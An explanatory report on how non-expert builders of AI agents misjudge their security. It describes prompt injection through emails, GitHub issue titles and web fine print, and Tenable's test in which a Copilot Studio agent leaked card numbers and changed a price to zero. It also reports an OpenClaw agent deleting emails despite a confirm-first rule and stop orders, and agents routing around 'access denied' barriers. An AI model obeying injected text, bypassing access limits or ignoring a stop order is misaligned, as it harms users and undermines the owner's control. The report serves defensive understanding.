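# How non-expert builders misunderstand the security of the AI agents they deploy

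## Who builds AI agents without security training, and how such agents are attacked

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, connected to tools so that it can act as well as write. A tool is an operation the agent can call, such as reading a file, searching a customer database, sending an email or making a payment. The industry has not settled on a definition of "agent", as the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an association of large AI developers, admits. The programmer Simon Willison's version is short enough to remember, and Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, adopt it: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." (LLM stands for large language model.)

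Connecting a model to a mailbox or a company database used to be a programmer's job. Now it often takes only a login, a menu and a few sentences of plain English, so people with no security training do it too. These non-expert builders configure agents and put them to use, for themselves or for others. They make security decisions, whether or not they think of them that way, when they choose which accounts an agent can reach, who can write to it and what it can do without asking.

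### What they build with

The oldest products of this sort are trigger-action services such as IFTTT and Zapier. The builder writes a rule such as "if an email arrives with an attachment, save the attachment to a cloud folder." A plain rule like this has no language model in it. The builder picks the action once, and it stays the same whatever the email contains. But the builder has also linked two accounts and left the link open, which matters later.

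No-code agent builders add a language model to tools that non-programmers can use. In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, the best-known example, an employee describes the agent's job in ordinary language, picks data sources and tools, and publishes the result to colleagues or customers. Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* (2026) reports that more than 80% of the largest American companies had active agents built with low-code or no-code tools, based on the company's own usage data for November 2025. An agent counts as active if it is in production and has had at least one exchange with a user, or one run on its own, in 28 days, so a company with a single little-used agent counts the same as a company with thousands. Figures for the number of agents are rougher still. Cloud Wars, a trade publication, quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying that customers made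 three million agents with SharePoint and Copilot Studio in one fiscal year. On November 17, 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its registry for company agents, which had opened in May. That total includes agents that professional developers build on platforms such as Amazon Bedrock, so it doesn't show how many non-experts have made.

None of these numbers identify the builders, but Microsoft states that employees "in various positions" now create agents and that 29% of employees have used agents their employer never approved. The 29% figure comes from a survey of data security professionals, not of employees in general.

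Self-hosted personal agents run on the user's own machine. OpenClaw, the most popular, takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp and can work with the owner's files, mail, calendar and web accounts. Peter Steinberger began it as a weekend project in November 2025. By August 26, 2026, it had about 388,000 stars and 81,000 forks on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*. A star is a bookmark and a fork is a copy of the code, so neither figure shows how many people use it. Two other signs better suggest that its audience includes people who aren't programmers. Vincent Koc, the project's chief architect, told GitHub that a good proportion of the accepted first-time code contributions came from non-developers with "a specific problem and a need", who had an agent write the code. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0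 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) also reported in September that version 2.0 was easier to install.

The AI agent software OpenClaw is meant to run locally or behind a protected connection, but Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that an internet scan found more than 21,000 copies reachable from the public internet on January 31, 2026. Some of these copies may still require a password, and a scan cannot show whether the owner was a beginner who exposed the agent carelessly or an engineer who did it on purpose.

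Finally, services such as Lovable use a model to write a whole application from the builder's description of what it should do. Many builders will never read the code, including the lines that control which visitors can see which records. The app may contain an agent, or someone's agent may later query its database.

### How an agent handles one email

An online shop owner might spend an hour every morning answering questions about deliveries. To save that time, the owner sets up an agent with one tool for reading incoming email, one for looking up orders and one for sending replies. Pirch and colleagues describe the working cycle of OpenClaw-style agents in detail, and for the shop it would run as follows.

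1. A customer's email arrives and starts the agent. The software around the model, called the runtime, can check whether this sender is allowed to talk to the agent. A shop has to let everybody in.
2. The runtime assembles the text that the model will receive. This begins with the builder's instructions (also called the system prompt), in which the owner has written something like "Answer customers' questions about their orders. Never reveal one customer's order to another." Descriptions of the three tools follow, then anything relevant from the agent's stored memory, then the customer's email.
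3. The model takes in all of this and produces its next piece of output. Here it is a request to call the lookup tool with an order number. The runtime carries out the lookup and adds the result to the end of the text.
4. The model takes in the longer text and produces another output, this time a request to send a reply. The cycle repeats until the model signals that it has finished or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

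The lookup in step 3 needs credentials, such as a login or digital key for the order system. If the owner connected the agent through their own account, the agent uses the owner's credentials on behalf of everyone who writes in. The order system receives a valid login from somebody entitled to see every order, and it cannot detect that a stranger's email set off the request. OpenClaw needs a lot of this kind of access to be useful. Pirch and colleagues list keys for the language model, logins for the user's services, and local files.

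Agents can also have their own accounts. Moore (2026), in *Delegate shared business processes to agents that are more persistent and proactive*, announced such accounts for Copilot Studio in October, along with memory and triggers that start an agent without a person's prompt. Microsoft intends these agents to belong to the organisation and to remain in use after their builders leave the job. A separate account can have fewer permissions than the builder's, but someone has to restrict it.

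The builder's instructions give less control over the agent than their name suggests. In OpenClaw-style agents, they are stored in ordinary text files, and Pirch and colleagues describe the contents as suggestions to the model that no mechanism enforces. Text that comes later in the cycle can override them. The same is true of skills, which are add-on packages of instructions, often with code, that give an agent a new ability. Online marketplaces offer more than a million of them. Pirch and colleagues say it is a common misconception that a skill sets a fixed sequence of actions; the model actually chooses the tools anew on each run. Their claim that the misconception is common rests on their impression as security researchers, as they did not survey users.

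### How a stranger's email becomes an instruction

Suppose a stranger emails the shop. Most of the email is an ordinary question about delivery times, but part of it tells the agent to find another named customer's order and include the details in its reply. The model receives this in the same stream of text as the owner's instructions, and it may treat the stranger's request as part of its job. If it does, it calls the lookup tool, which opens the record with the owner's credentials, and sends the stranger the other customer's address and purchases. The attack requires no stolen password, and every tool works as designed.

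Prompt injection is an attack in which the model treats text that the agent reads as an instruction. The Frontier Model Forum attributes it to the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. It distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker writes to the system, from indirect injection, in which the attacker plants text in a web page or document that the agent will later fetch. Pirch and colleagues examined four popular agents of the OpenClaw type and found that all four mixed trusted and untrusted material in one shared text. Many attacks fail because developers train models to rank the builder's instructions above anything from outside, and some developers add filters that look for attacks. These measures make an attack less likely to succeed but do not guarantee that it will fail.

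Attackers can reach an agent through email or any other untrusted input, meaning text the agent reads that someone other than its builder or authorised user could have written. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes chat messages, posts in public channels, web pages, documents and third-party skills among these routes. Where several people share one agent, another user can be the source. If the shop's customers can type a delivery note at checkout, the owner's own order system can also carry a stranger's text to the model, because lookup results include the note. An agent with memory may store a planted instruction and act on it days after the email that contained it has gone.

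The leak can happen only when the agent has private data, untrusted input and a way to send data out. Practitioners call this combination the "lethal trifecta", and the Frontier Model Forum describes a proposal to forbid any one agent from having all three. Removing any one would stop the stranger from getting the other customer's order, but some are harder for a shop to give up than others.

Untrusted input is the hardest to remove. An agent that answers only senders the owner already trusts is of little use for customer service, and an existing customer can send a hostile email too. The agent's ability to send data out is easier to restrict. The agent could write drafts and leave the sending to the owner, which works as long as the owner reads them. Access to private data is the best thing to restrict. The owner, or whoever makes the lookup tool, can have it return only orders placed from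 the email address that wrote in. They can also have the reply go to that same address, since senders can forge the address an email appears to come from. A stranger's email may still influence the model, but the lookup will not return anyone else's order. However, a customer who writes from an address they didn't order with gets no help until the owner steps in.

The restriction has to be built into the tool. The instruction "Never reveal one customer's order to another" removes none of the three ingredients, because the agent can still do everything it could do before. Preventing the data leak would not stop every attack either. Jin and colleagues also list destructive actions among an attacker's aims, and if the shop's agent could cancel orders or issue refunds, a hostile email might trigger those actions without any private data leaving the shop.

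### What the builder believes, and when it matters

The shop owner sees only emails coming in and sensible answers going out, and plans accordingly. The owner is relying on a mental model, a working picture of how a system behaves that a person uses to predict what it will do. Three beliefs in that model matter for security.

The owner may suppose that the agent can see only the order under discussion, when its credentials give it access to every order. The owner may also think of an email as something the agent only reads, and not realize that the text can redirect it. Finally, the owner may believe that writing "never reveal" is enough to keep the agent from revealing something. A builder can be right about one of these points and wrong about another. For example, someone who has heard of prompt injection may still trust a firmly worded instruction to prevent it.

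These beliefs have most of their effect before the agent runs, when the builder configures it. Configuring an agent means choosing its accounts, tools and instructions, and deciding who may talk to it and when it must ask permission. Supervising it means watching a run, approving or refusing actions, and checking afterwards what happened. The shop owner may do both. In a company, an employee may configure an agent for two hundred colleagues who did not choose its permissions and cannot see them. A study of people who approve an agent's actions is therefore evidence about supervisors, and applying its results to builders requires further argument.

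*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that the setup stage concerns people. The researchers used a language model to help sort 73,093 Reddit posts from early 2026 in which people described their own experience of OpenClaw, recording what each poster cared about and which part of the agent was involved. Compared with how often each part came up overall, posters' concerns clustered around the conditions set for a run: installation, cost, the extent of the agent's access, when it needed permission and what records it kept. In posts about overseeing the agent, people mostly reported that what they cared about had gone unmet, though people also tend to post about oversight when it has failed. The posters were self-selected, many presumably both built and supervised their own agent, and the coding did not record whether anyone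 had security training.

### Three explanations for a risky agent

Suppose the shop owner has given the agent the whole order database. Researchers and vendors have explained choices like this in three ways.

The owner's choice has three possible explanations. The first is that the owner misunderstands the risk and would have chosen differently with more accurate beliefs. Interviews with OpenClaw users are part of the evidence for this. The second is that the owner understands the danger well enough and reasonably accepts it to save an hour every morning. The third is that beliefs mattered less than the product's defaults. The product offered the whole database as its standard connection, the owner clicked through, and most people would have done the same whatever they believed. Microsoft's list of common agent misconfigurations helps test this explanation. Warnings and training should help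 if mistaken beliefs are the cause, but should help much less if the owner has already weighed the risk or simply accepted the platform's defaults.

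## The case that builders do not know what access they have granted

The shop owner who gave an agent the whole order database may have misjudged its access in several ways. The owner may not know what the connection covers. The owner may know that it covers every order but not that the agent uses the owner's login to respond to anyone who writes in. Or the owner may expect the access to end with the task, when the connection stays open for months and can remain open after the agent is gone.

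There is good evidence that people have only a vague idea of what access they have granted, and fair evidence that they are unsure how long it lasts. There is almost no evidence about whose authority people think an agent is using. Little of the evidence comes from people known to have configured an agent without security training.

### Why an agent's reach is hard to see

Even a careful builder could misjudge how much access an agent has in total. Jin and colleagues write that OpenClaw gives its tools broad authority and has no fine-grained way to keep one tool's permissions separate from another's. They warn that permissions that look reasonable one by one can add up to more than the owner expected. For example, an agent with one tool that reads local files and another that posts messages can post the contents of those files. Jin and colleagues also cite an evaluation that found security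 vulnerabilities in about 26% of the tools contributed by OpenClaw's community, so a tool's description is an unreliable guide to what it exposes.

A single setting can give access that a builder did not mean to grant. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that anyone can configure by writing instructions and uploading files. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025) describes a version in which those files become downloadable once the builder switches on the code interpreter, an option for running Python programs. A builder might switch it on to get charts, and nothing in its name indicates that it affects access to the files. This shows that builders can expose files without knowing it, but not how many do.

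### What people could say about their agents

For *What Did It Actually Do?*, Peng and Li (2026) questioned 16 people aged 20 to 38, recruited through university mailing lists, social media, online communities for AI tools and personal referrals. Some had little or no technical background, some were technical users who had configured AI tools, and some were expert deployers, such as developers who had installed or inspected agents in real settings. Peng and Li do not give the size of each group. Several participants had used OpenClaw or something close to it, but others knew such agents only from tutorials, news, installation services or more technical friends, so not all of the participants were builders.

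The interviewers used two scenarios so that participants would discuss more than general worries. In one, the participant considered installing a skill written by a third party. In the other, an agent ran a Python project on a local computer, which can involve downloading other software, changing configuration files and leaving programs running afterwards. The interviewers also asked about specific things an agent might reach, including files, browser data, system settings and the keys that let programs log in to online services.

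Twelve of the 16 recognized that skills could be risky but had no concrete idea what a skill can do. One was "not sure whether it was actually running code" or only giving the agent directions. Another did not know whether to picture "an extension, a script, or just a smarter prompt", and thought some of these were much more dangerous than others.

The difference matters less than that participant thought. Skills often combine instructions with code, so each picture is partly right. A skill made only of text can also do harm, because the agent may follow the text using whatever tools it already has. A builder who finds no code in a skill therefore can't assume that it is safe.

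Participants also underestimated how much an agent can do once it has started a task. Many at first described it as an advanced chatbot, then revised this when the interviewers mentioned editing files, installing packages or opening network ports. Some assumed that the agent would check with them before each meaningful action; one had imagined that "it would kind of stop and ask me a lot". Several could name one or two sensitive things, such as documents or login keys, but overlooked the browser's saved data and tasks left running in the background. Peng and Li give no counts for these findings.

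The interviews are a limited measure of builders' errors. Nobody checked the answers against the settings of a particular agent. Whether an agent stops to ask depends on its configuration. In the posts that Ma and colleagues collected, some Reddit users complained that OpenClaw asked them about things they had already approved, so a person who expected questions would have been right about some setups. Also, almost anyone asked to list everything a program can access will leave something out.

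Even so, the omissions matter, because builders who think of browser passwords only when an interviewer brings them up will probably not think of them when setting up an agent on their own.

Developers can also be unaware of the access they have granted. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of developers who use AI coding assistants, describes one participant who realized only during a coding session that the agent could run scripts on his computer. He found this alarming and said he would halt the agent at any sign of a script he had not asked for.

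The interviews include no record of how the participants' own agents were set up. Internet scans can find risky setups, but they don't show what the owners believed. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) recounts the journalist Brian Krebs's report in March that hundreds of OpenClaw administration pages were open to the internet, leaking configuration files containing login secrets. To show that a mistaken belief led to a risky agent, researchers would need to know both what a person believed and how that person's agent was set up.

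### Trusting whoever installed it

Fourteen of Peng and Li's 16 participants had often approached agents because of urgency, pressure or other people's influence, rather than after deliberately considering security. One felt that "if I did not learn it now, I would be left behind". Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) reports a similar complaint from China, where OpenClaw is nicknamed the lobster, that people who install one worry about the running costs and people who don't are afraid of missing out.

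Gordon (2026), in *'Raise a lobster'*, described a craze in March in which people queued to have OpenClaw installed on their laptops. Among Peng and Li's participants, the non-technical ones often treated installation as a service or a hurdle rather than as a security decision. One would look for a helper because "I would not know what those commands or settings really mean". Another would trust a knowledgeable friend's setup more than their own inspection. Participants judged skills in much the same way, by popularity, recommendations and how professional the tutorial looked. Few said they would regularly read a skill's code, and even the technical users did so selectively.

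Asking a competent friend for help is reasonable and may well produce a safer agent than a beginner would build alone. But the friend makes choices about access that the owner never sees, and the owner may later connect a mailbox or a bank account to a setup the friend intended for a harmless task. Someone writing a tutorial knows even less about what the reader will connect.

The evidence here is thinner than that on skills. The only count Peng and Li give for this finding is two of 16, for low-friction installation, and several of the participants they quote were describing what they would do rather than what they had done. One Reddit user in Ma and colleagues' collection actually had OpenClaw running within a day, and was sure they would have given up halfway without a guide.

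Knowing the name of a precaution didn't always help either. Some technical participants mentioned Docker, which runs software in a compartment separate from the rest of the computer, but one who had heard of it could not explain what it would protect against. Docker can keep an agent away from the owner's other files, but it doesn't limit the agent's access to a mailbox the owner has connected to it.

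### What Reddit users said about access

The Reddit posts are partly evidence against this, since many people who wrote there about the risks of OpenClaw seem to have known very well that access was the problem.

Ma and colleagues began with 1,100,308 posts and comments from January 31 to April 26, 2026 that mentioned OpenClaw or one of its earlier names. An automated screen kept 187,479 that appeared to describe the writer's own experience. A language model, GPT-5 mini, then picked out one passage from each post and labeled it. The labels recorded the writer's concern, the part of the agent involved, whether the writer's wish had been met, and any consequence for the writer that the passage mentioned. Removing posts without usable labels left the 73,093 in the main analysis.

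They checked the screen on 50 posts. Human coders agreed that 90% of the posts it kept were first-hand accounts, and it found 78% of the accounts that the coders identified. To check the labels, six people working in pairs reviewed 400 posts. The model's labels matched the reviewers' decisions 90% to 99% of the time, depending on the type of label.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the reviewers saw the model's label before deciding, and a box left blank counted as agreement. The researchers had also used the same 400 posts to develop the coding scheme. The model scored only 0.64 for values and 0.60 for consequences on a measure that weights rare and common labels equally, where 1 is perfect. This matters for security because exposure to risk was one of the rare labels, applied to 1,026 of the 44,767 posts that reported any consequence.

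Most of those risk posts (719) were grouped as being about what the agent is allowed to access and who controls that access. One researcher read a random sample of 20 and discussed the coding with colleagues. From this reading, Ma and colleagues concluded that users described the risk as access they had granted, not damage they had suffered, and that they had set this access when they installed the agent. One poster was afraid to connect OpenClaw to company data. Another complained that the software's default settings left its control page open to anyone who found the address, and listed four protections that the owner had to add.

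The conclusion rests on 20 passages, not 73,093 posts. It also partly reflects the sorting, because the researchers had already placed these posts in a group defined by access. If someone whose agent deleted the wrong folder complained that it was unreliable, the model could have put that post in a different group. The absence of damage is more informative than the focus on access, but the sample left out 307 of the risk posts.

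Even if the finding holds, it conflicts with the interviews on one point. These posters saw the danger in the setup stage, while many of Peng and Li's participants had little idea where an agent's authority came from. The finding does not show that the posters knew what access they had granted, because a person can know that access is decided at setup and still be wrong about what they decided. One poster was still asking whether the agent could "touch anything outside the workspace indirectly", the kind of question the interviewees could not answer.

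The two methods would also give different pictures of the same population. Interviewers can ask about browser passwords even if the participant has never thought about them. Reddit users write about what is already on their minds, so someone who does not know that the agent can read those passwords will not post about it. Using a model to analyze more posts would not reveal this ignorance.

### Whether expertise explains the difference

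Reddit posters who write about access may also know more than those who don't. One gave each agent its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that isolates it from everything else. Another ran OpenClaw on a rented server so it could not reach personal files. People who never get the software working have no permissions to write about, and one poster gave up after three failed installations.

But the posters also include beginners. One user with no coding knowledge asked how to let OpenClaw open programs and search the web. Another poster, of unknown background, was arranging a phone number and a debit card for the agent, and clearly knew what access that involved. Ma and colleagues could not tell how many people had written the posts, but they describe the posters as early adopters. The people who wrote about access were probably more expert than OpenClaw's users in general, but nobody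 has measured this.

Expertise might not close the gap. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about coding agents, which the practitioners mostly supervised as part of their work. Almost half of the interviewees said they understood the agent's behavior only partly or not at all. They could follow the output and the visible changes, but were less sure how the agent decided what to do or how it used their data.

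In the survey, by contrast, 73% claimed full understanding. The two samples differ, so the gap has no single explanation, but interviews allow follow-up questions, unlike a tick-box survey. The survey answers are also hard to reconcile with each other, since 63% of respondents had doubted whether agents were really doing what they claimed to be doing. Asking builders in a questionnaire whether they understand their agents' access would probably produce reassuring answers of little value.

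### Simple pictures and misplaced trust

People were connecting chatbots to other services well before OpenClaw. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) reports a UK survey from the summer of 2024 in which at least 16% of participants had given a chatbot access to other programs. The survey did not measure what participants understood about that access.

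For *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 chatbot users in the United States about how they understood these systems. Participants included students, construction workers and software engineers, but none took part as a builder. Each worked through a hotel booking with Google's Gemini, which used Google's own hotel service, and with ChatGPT, which used an add-on from the travel company Expedia. They then drew where they thought their information went.

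Participants' drawings of Gemini fell into four types. Nine participants drew the chatbot passing their details straight to the hotel service. Four thought the chatbot did the main work and passed information to Google to finish the booking, four saw it as an interface to Google, and four treated the chatbot and Google as one thing. For ChatGPT, all 21 drew the same short chain from user to chatbot to Expedia and left out OpenAI, the company that runs ChatGPT. All but one had privacy concerns about Gemini, while 16 of the 21 had none about ChatGPT.

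Wang and colleagues infer that the simpler picture led to higher trust. They say it was no more accurate than the others, since they consider all four incomplete or wrong. If they are right about the link, this is a problem for builders, because people who picture less of the system will see fewer reasons to worry.

In the study's table of participants, the nine people who drew the simple chain for Gemini also drew it for ChatGPT, yet eight of them had concerns about Gemini and only three had concerns about ChatGPT. Something other than the simplicity of the picture must account for most of that drop. Familiarity is the obvious candidate, because participants recognized Expedia's logo and already used the site, whereas several distrusted Google's handling of data. The products also behaved differently, since ChatGPT sent people to Expedia to finish the booking, while Gemini appeared to complete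 it.

So the study is better evidence that people trust familiar names than that simple pictures create trust. A menu of well-known logos might reassure builders in the same way, though Wang and colleagues did not test that.

### Access that outlasts the task

Peng and Li's participants were not confident that they could get rid of an agent. One said that after uninstalling it, "I would not know whether it is really gone". Others wondered about leftover packages, changed settings and stored credentials. The worry was strongest among the less technical participants, but technical users shared it. Peng and Li do not report how many participants had this worry.

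Removing OpenClaw's main program can leave its background service running, and OpenClaw's *Uninstall* has separate directions for that case. The manual steps are to stop the service, uninstall it, delete the stored data and configuration, and, optionally, delete the agent's working folder. An owner who keeps the configuration file somewhere unusual has to find and delete that too. Deleting a key from a computer also does not cancel it at the service that issued it, so anyone who copied the key can keep using it until the owner revokes it there.

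Cao and Jiang reported in *China's OpenClaw users paid to install viral AI agent* that sellers in China were offering to remove OpenClaw for users who had earlier paid to have it installed. City News Service found removal advertised at 299 yuan with a promise of "no residual files", compared with 500 yuan or more for some installations. Sellers evidently expected customers to care about files left behind. The advertisements don't show how many people bought the service or whether it worked.

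Someone who is unsure whether access persists may check, or pay someone to check, while someone who believes it has ended will do nothing. Peng and Li mostly document the uncertainty, and mention only in passing that some people hoped uninstalling would be enough to end access.

Older research on account connections more directly suggests that people forget access they have granted. *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts* (Balash, 2021) describes a survey in which 52% of 432 Google users remembered giving at least one outside app access to their account. When the researchers checked the accounts of 214 of these users in a follow-up, 67% had such an app authorized. The difference may not be due to forgetting, because the second group was a subset of the first and may not have been typical of it. The researchers still considered the problem serious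 enough to suggest that Google automatically revoke access for apps that fall out of use. Their participants were account holders who had approved an app, years before agents like OpenClaw existed. A builder who connects an agent to a Google account grants access in a similar way, so the result probably applies to builders too, but that is an inference.

### Whose authority the agent uses

An owner could know every file and account an agent can open, and exactly how to shut it down, and still not realize that other people can use that access by talking to the agent. There is less evidence that builders make this mistake than the others, but it may be the most serious one for a builder who shares an agent.

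The studies were poorly placed to find confusion about whose authority an agent uses. Peng and Li's scenarios concerned an agent on a person's own computer, where the owner and the user are normally the same. They noticed that participants confused what an agent could do in principle with what it had permission to do in a given session, but that confusion is about how much authority the agent has. Wang and colleagues' participants logged in through a shared laboratory account with a made-up profile, so they never lent the chatbot any authority of their own.

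The Reddit posts contain mixed hints about whether builders know what access they have granted. One poster ran OpenClaw as an assistant for their whole immediate family, and the published excerpt does not show whether the relatives could reach the poster's own accounts through it. Another had clearly thought about outsiders. Their agent checked the Telegram identity of someone messaging it and shut the conversation down.

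The question matters most in companies, where an agent may run on the builder's credentials for everyone who talks to it. None of these studies tested this by asking employees who had published such an agent what a colleague could retrieve through it and comparing their answers with the agent's actual permissions.

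## The case that builders expect the model to obey them and nobody else

A builder can know exactly which records an agent can open and whose login it uses, and still feel safe because they have given it instructions. The owner of the online shop gave the agent access to the whole order database but also wrote, "Never reveal one customer's order to another." The wide access would hardly matter if that instruction reliably prevented disclosure.

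A builder who relies on written instructions to keep an agent secure has to believe that the model will follow them, and that it will treat text from anybody else, such as a customer's email, only as material to read. Both beliefs depend on the model treating the builder's words differently from everyone else's.

### Why the two beliefs go together

The model receives the owner's instructions and incoming emails in one stream of text, although the owner sees them in separate places, with a box for instructions and an inbox for emails. Training only leads the model to give the owner's instructions more weight, so it can disregard them, or act on a sentence in a stranger's email, more easily than the owner might expect from the configuration screen.

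Many security professionals get this wrong too, thinking of prompt injection as a new version of SQL injection, an old and well-understood attack on websites. In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the British government's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is dangerous.

SQL is the language websites use to send commands to their databases. A badly written website builds those commands by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, for example into a box that asks for a surname. A visitor who types SQL instead can get the database to carry it out, and may be able to copy or change every record. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the database a command with a gap in it and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the gap. The database then treats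 the text as a surname, whatever it contains.

Parameterised queries work because a database has a fixed distinction between commands and data, which a language model lacks. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications, one of which contains a hidden instruction to approve the applicant. Marking the application as data and training the model both make a successful attack less likely. Scanning for known phrases is less promising because an attacker can reword the request endlessly. David C thinks there is a good chance that no defence will ever match the guarantee of a parameterised query.

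The professionals make a different mistake from the shop owner. They know that text can act as a command, but they expect that somebody has already fixed the problem or soon will. David C bases this on conversations with colleagues rather than a survey, and the evidence doesn't cover people without security training, who may never have considered the question.

### Instructions and enforced limits

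David C recommends thinking of the model as a deputy that outsiders can confuse. The deputy has powers that outsiders lack, and one of them may talk it into using those powers for them. A builder should therefore assume that anyone who can get text to the agent might be able to use any of its tools, and ask whether the worst result would be bearable. If not, the builder should restrict the tools with ordinary software, which applies the same rule whatever the model outputs.

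One simple version of this is that a model handling somebody's text should have no more privileges than that person has. David C credits this principle to an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A lookup tool follows it if it returns only the sender's own orders.

A written instruction only influences what the model is likely to request. An enforced limit applies after the model makes a request, so it holds even if a stranger has completely deceived the model.

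Enforced limits are crude, and a lot of useful work depends on judgement. Software that stops an agent from issuing refunds also stops the refunds that customers deserve. Nobody can write a rule in ordinary software that picks out the unimportant emails in an inbox, which is why people want a language model for the job. In that case, an owner can at best limit the damage, for instance by letting the agent move messages to a folder but not delete them.

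A limit also has to close every route to the thing it protects. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, includes a test of what agents do when they hit a barrier such as an "access denied" error. The older GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. The situations were mostly low-stakes and OpenAI had switched off its other safeguards, but no attacker was involved. If the shop's agent can't get an address from the order database, it may find the same address in the owner's sent mail.

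### A travel agent with strict instructions

Tenable, a security company, built an agent of the kind an office employee might make and then tried to get it to break its rules. *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk*, which Tenable published in December 2025, describes the test. The researchers used Microsoft's no-code builder to create an assistant for a fictional travel business. They connected it to a list of made-up customers with made-up credit card numbers, and gave it tools to create, read or change a booking. According to SecurityBrief UK, their instructions required the agent to verify a customer's identity before it shared any information or changed anything.

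At first the agent refused to reveal which tools it had. After the researchers reworded the request, it listed them all. They then asked for three reservations by number and received the card details attached to each one. Finally, they had it change the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0.

Tenable's researchers say they used no trick to get the card details, so that part of the attack doesn't fit Tenable's description of it all as prompt injection. They had chosen a tool that fetches a single record, expecting it to limit each customer to one booking, but the agent used the tool three times. Apparently nothing linked a reservation number to the person asking about it, so a customer who knew nothing about prompt injection could have done the same. The price change did use an injection, but it worked because permission to edit a booking covered every field, including the price.

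The identity rule may never have been able to work. Tenable describes no sign-in step and no tool for checking who a customer was, so the model could probably rely only on what the customer typed. The rule looks like a security measure to a builder, but to make it one, the builder would have to get customers to sign in and have the lookup tool return only their own bookings. The price is easier to protect. Tenable recommends limiting edits to the fields that customers need to change, even if that means splitting up the data.

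Tenable designed both the agent and the attack, and its article advertises a product it sells for securing AI systems. The company does not say how many attempts failed. The demonstration shows that an agent can give away card numbers despite strict instructions, but not how often this happens in real companies. It also doesn't show what an ordinary employee would have expected, since the people who built this agent were security researchers looking for flaws.

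### An agent told to confirm first

An agent can fail to follow instructions even when there is no attacker. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, gave an OpenClaw agent access to her email and told it to confirm before acting. It began rapidly deleting messages. She repeatedly ordered it to stop from her phone, but it kept going, and she had to run to the computer hosting it. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that her post about the incident received close to 10 million views.

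The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent had worked well on Yue's test inbox for weeks and had gained her trust. Her real inbox was much larger. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* reports that she believes the extra volume triggered compaction, in which the software around the model shortens older text to keep the total within the model's limit. The shortened version may leave out an instruction given at the start of the conversation.

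If she is right, the rule was no longer in the text that the model received, so the agent never decided to ignore her. The shop owner would be unlikely to imagine this kind of failure, because a person who agrees to ask before deleting things doesn't forget the agreement when the pile of letters gets bigger. A small test inbox could not have revealed the failure.

Yue called it a "rookie mistake", but her job is to make AI systems do what people intend, so she presumably knew better than almost anyone that a written instruction does not bind a model. Her case therefore fits poorly with the view that risky agents come from mistaken beliefs. Weeks of good behaviour by the agent seem to have influenced her more than what she knew in principle, and the same could happen to a builder who had taken a course on the subject. However, this is one person's account of one incident, which became famous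 partly because of who she was.

OpenAI has measured how much an instruction of this sort achieves. It tested agents in realistic office software, including email, messaging and sales systems, on tasks designed to be easy to get wrong. In some runs, the model also received a written confirmation policy on when to stop and get the user's approval. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy cut the share of runs with an unwanted outcome from 18.8% to 8.0%, and the share with an unauthorised transaction from 38.0% to 7.4%. The policy made less difference for GPT-6 Astra, which had lower rates to begin with. Its unwanted outcomes fell from 3.4% to 3.0%, and its unauthorised transactions from 6.8% to 4.3%.

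Asking an agent to confirm first is therefore worth doing, especially with a weaker model, but even the better one still made some unauthorised transactions. OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke mistakes, so mistakes should be less common in everyday work. For Yue's inbox, a mail tool could enforce confirmation by holding each deletion until the owner accepts it. Compaction could not remove that requirement, because it would not be in the text.

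### Text that looks harmless

Professional developers have also made the mistake of treating outside text as only something to read. Krebs on Security (2026) describes an attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant whose developers had set up an agent to sort problem reports on GitHub, which anyone with an account could file. On January 28 an attacker submitted a report whose title looked like a note about performance but contained an instruction to install a software package. According to the security firm grith.ai, the agent's setup did not properly check titles for hostile content. The attacker exploited several more weaknesses to get a malicious package into an official Cline update. Thousands of computers ended up with a copy of OpenClaw that had full system access, without their owners' consent.

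The title of a problem report looks harmless. The developers build AI agents for a living, yet they had let anyone reach the agent by writing a problem report.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, tested text that most people never read. They took 39 tasks from 19 real websites, such as finding an airline booking, and made six hostile versions of each page. One version added a box asking for irrelevant private information, such as a credit score. Another preselected a paid membership. In a third, which they call fine-print injection, a privacy policy popped up before the task was complete. The policy contained commands to the agent and wording that made the collection of unrelated data sound legitimate.

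The researchers ran six agents on all 234 pages. Each agent worked from browser screenshots and had a fictional man's details, including his income and health insurance number. The researchers counted the fine-print attack as successful if the agent carried out the buried command, for example by opening a phishing page and typing in private information irrelevant to the task.

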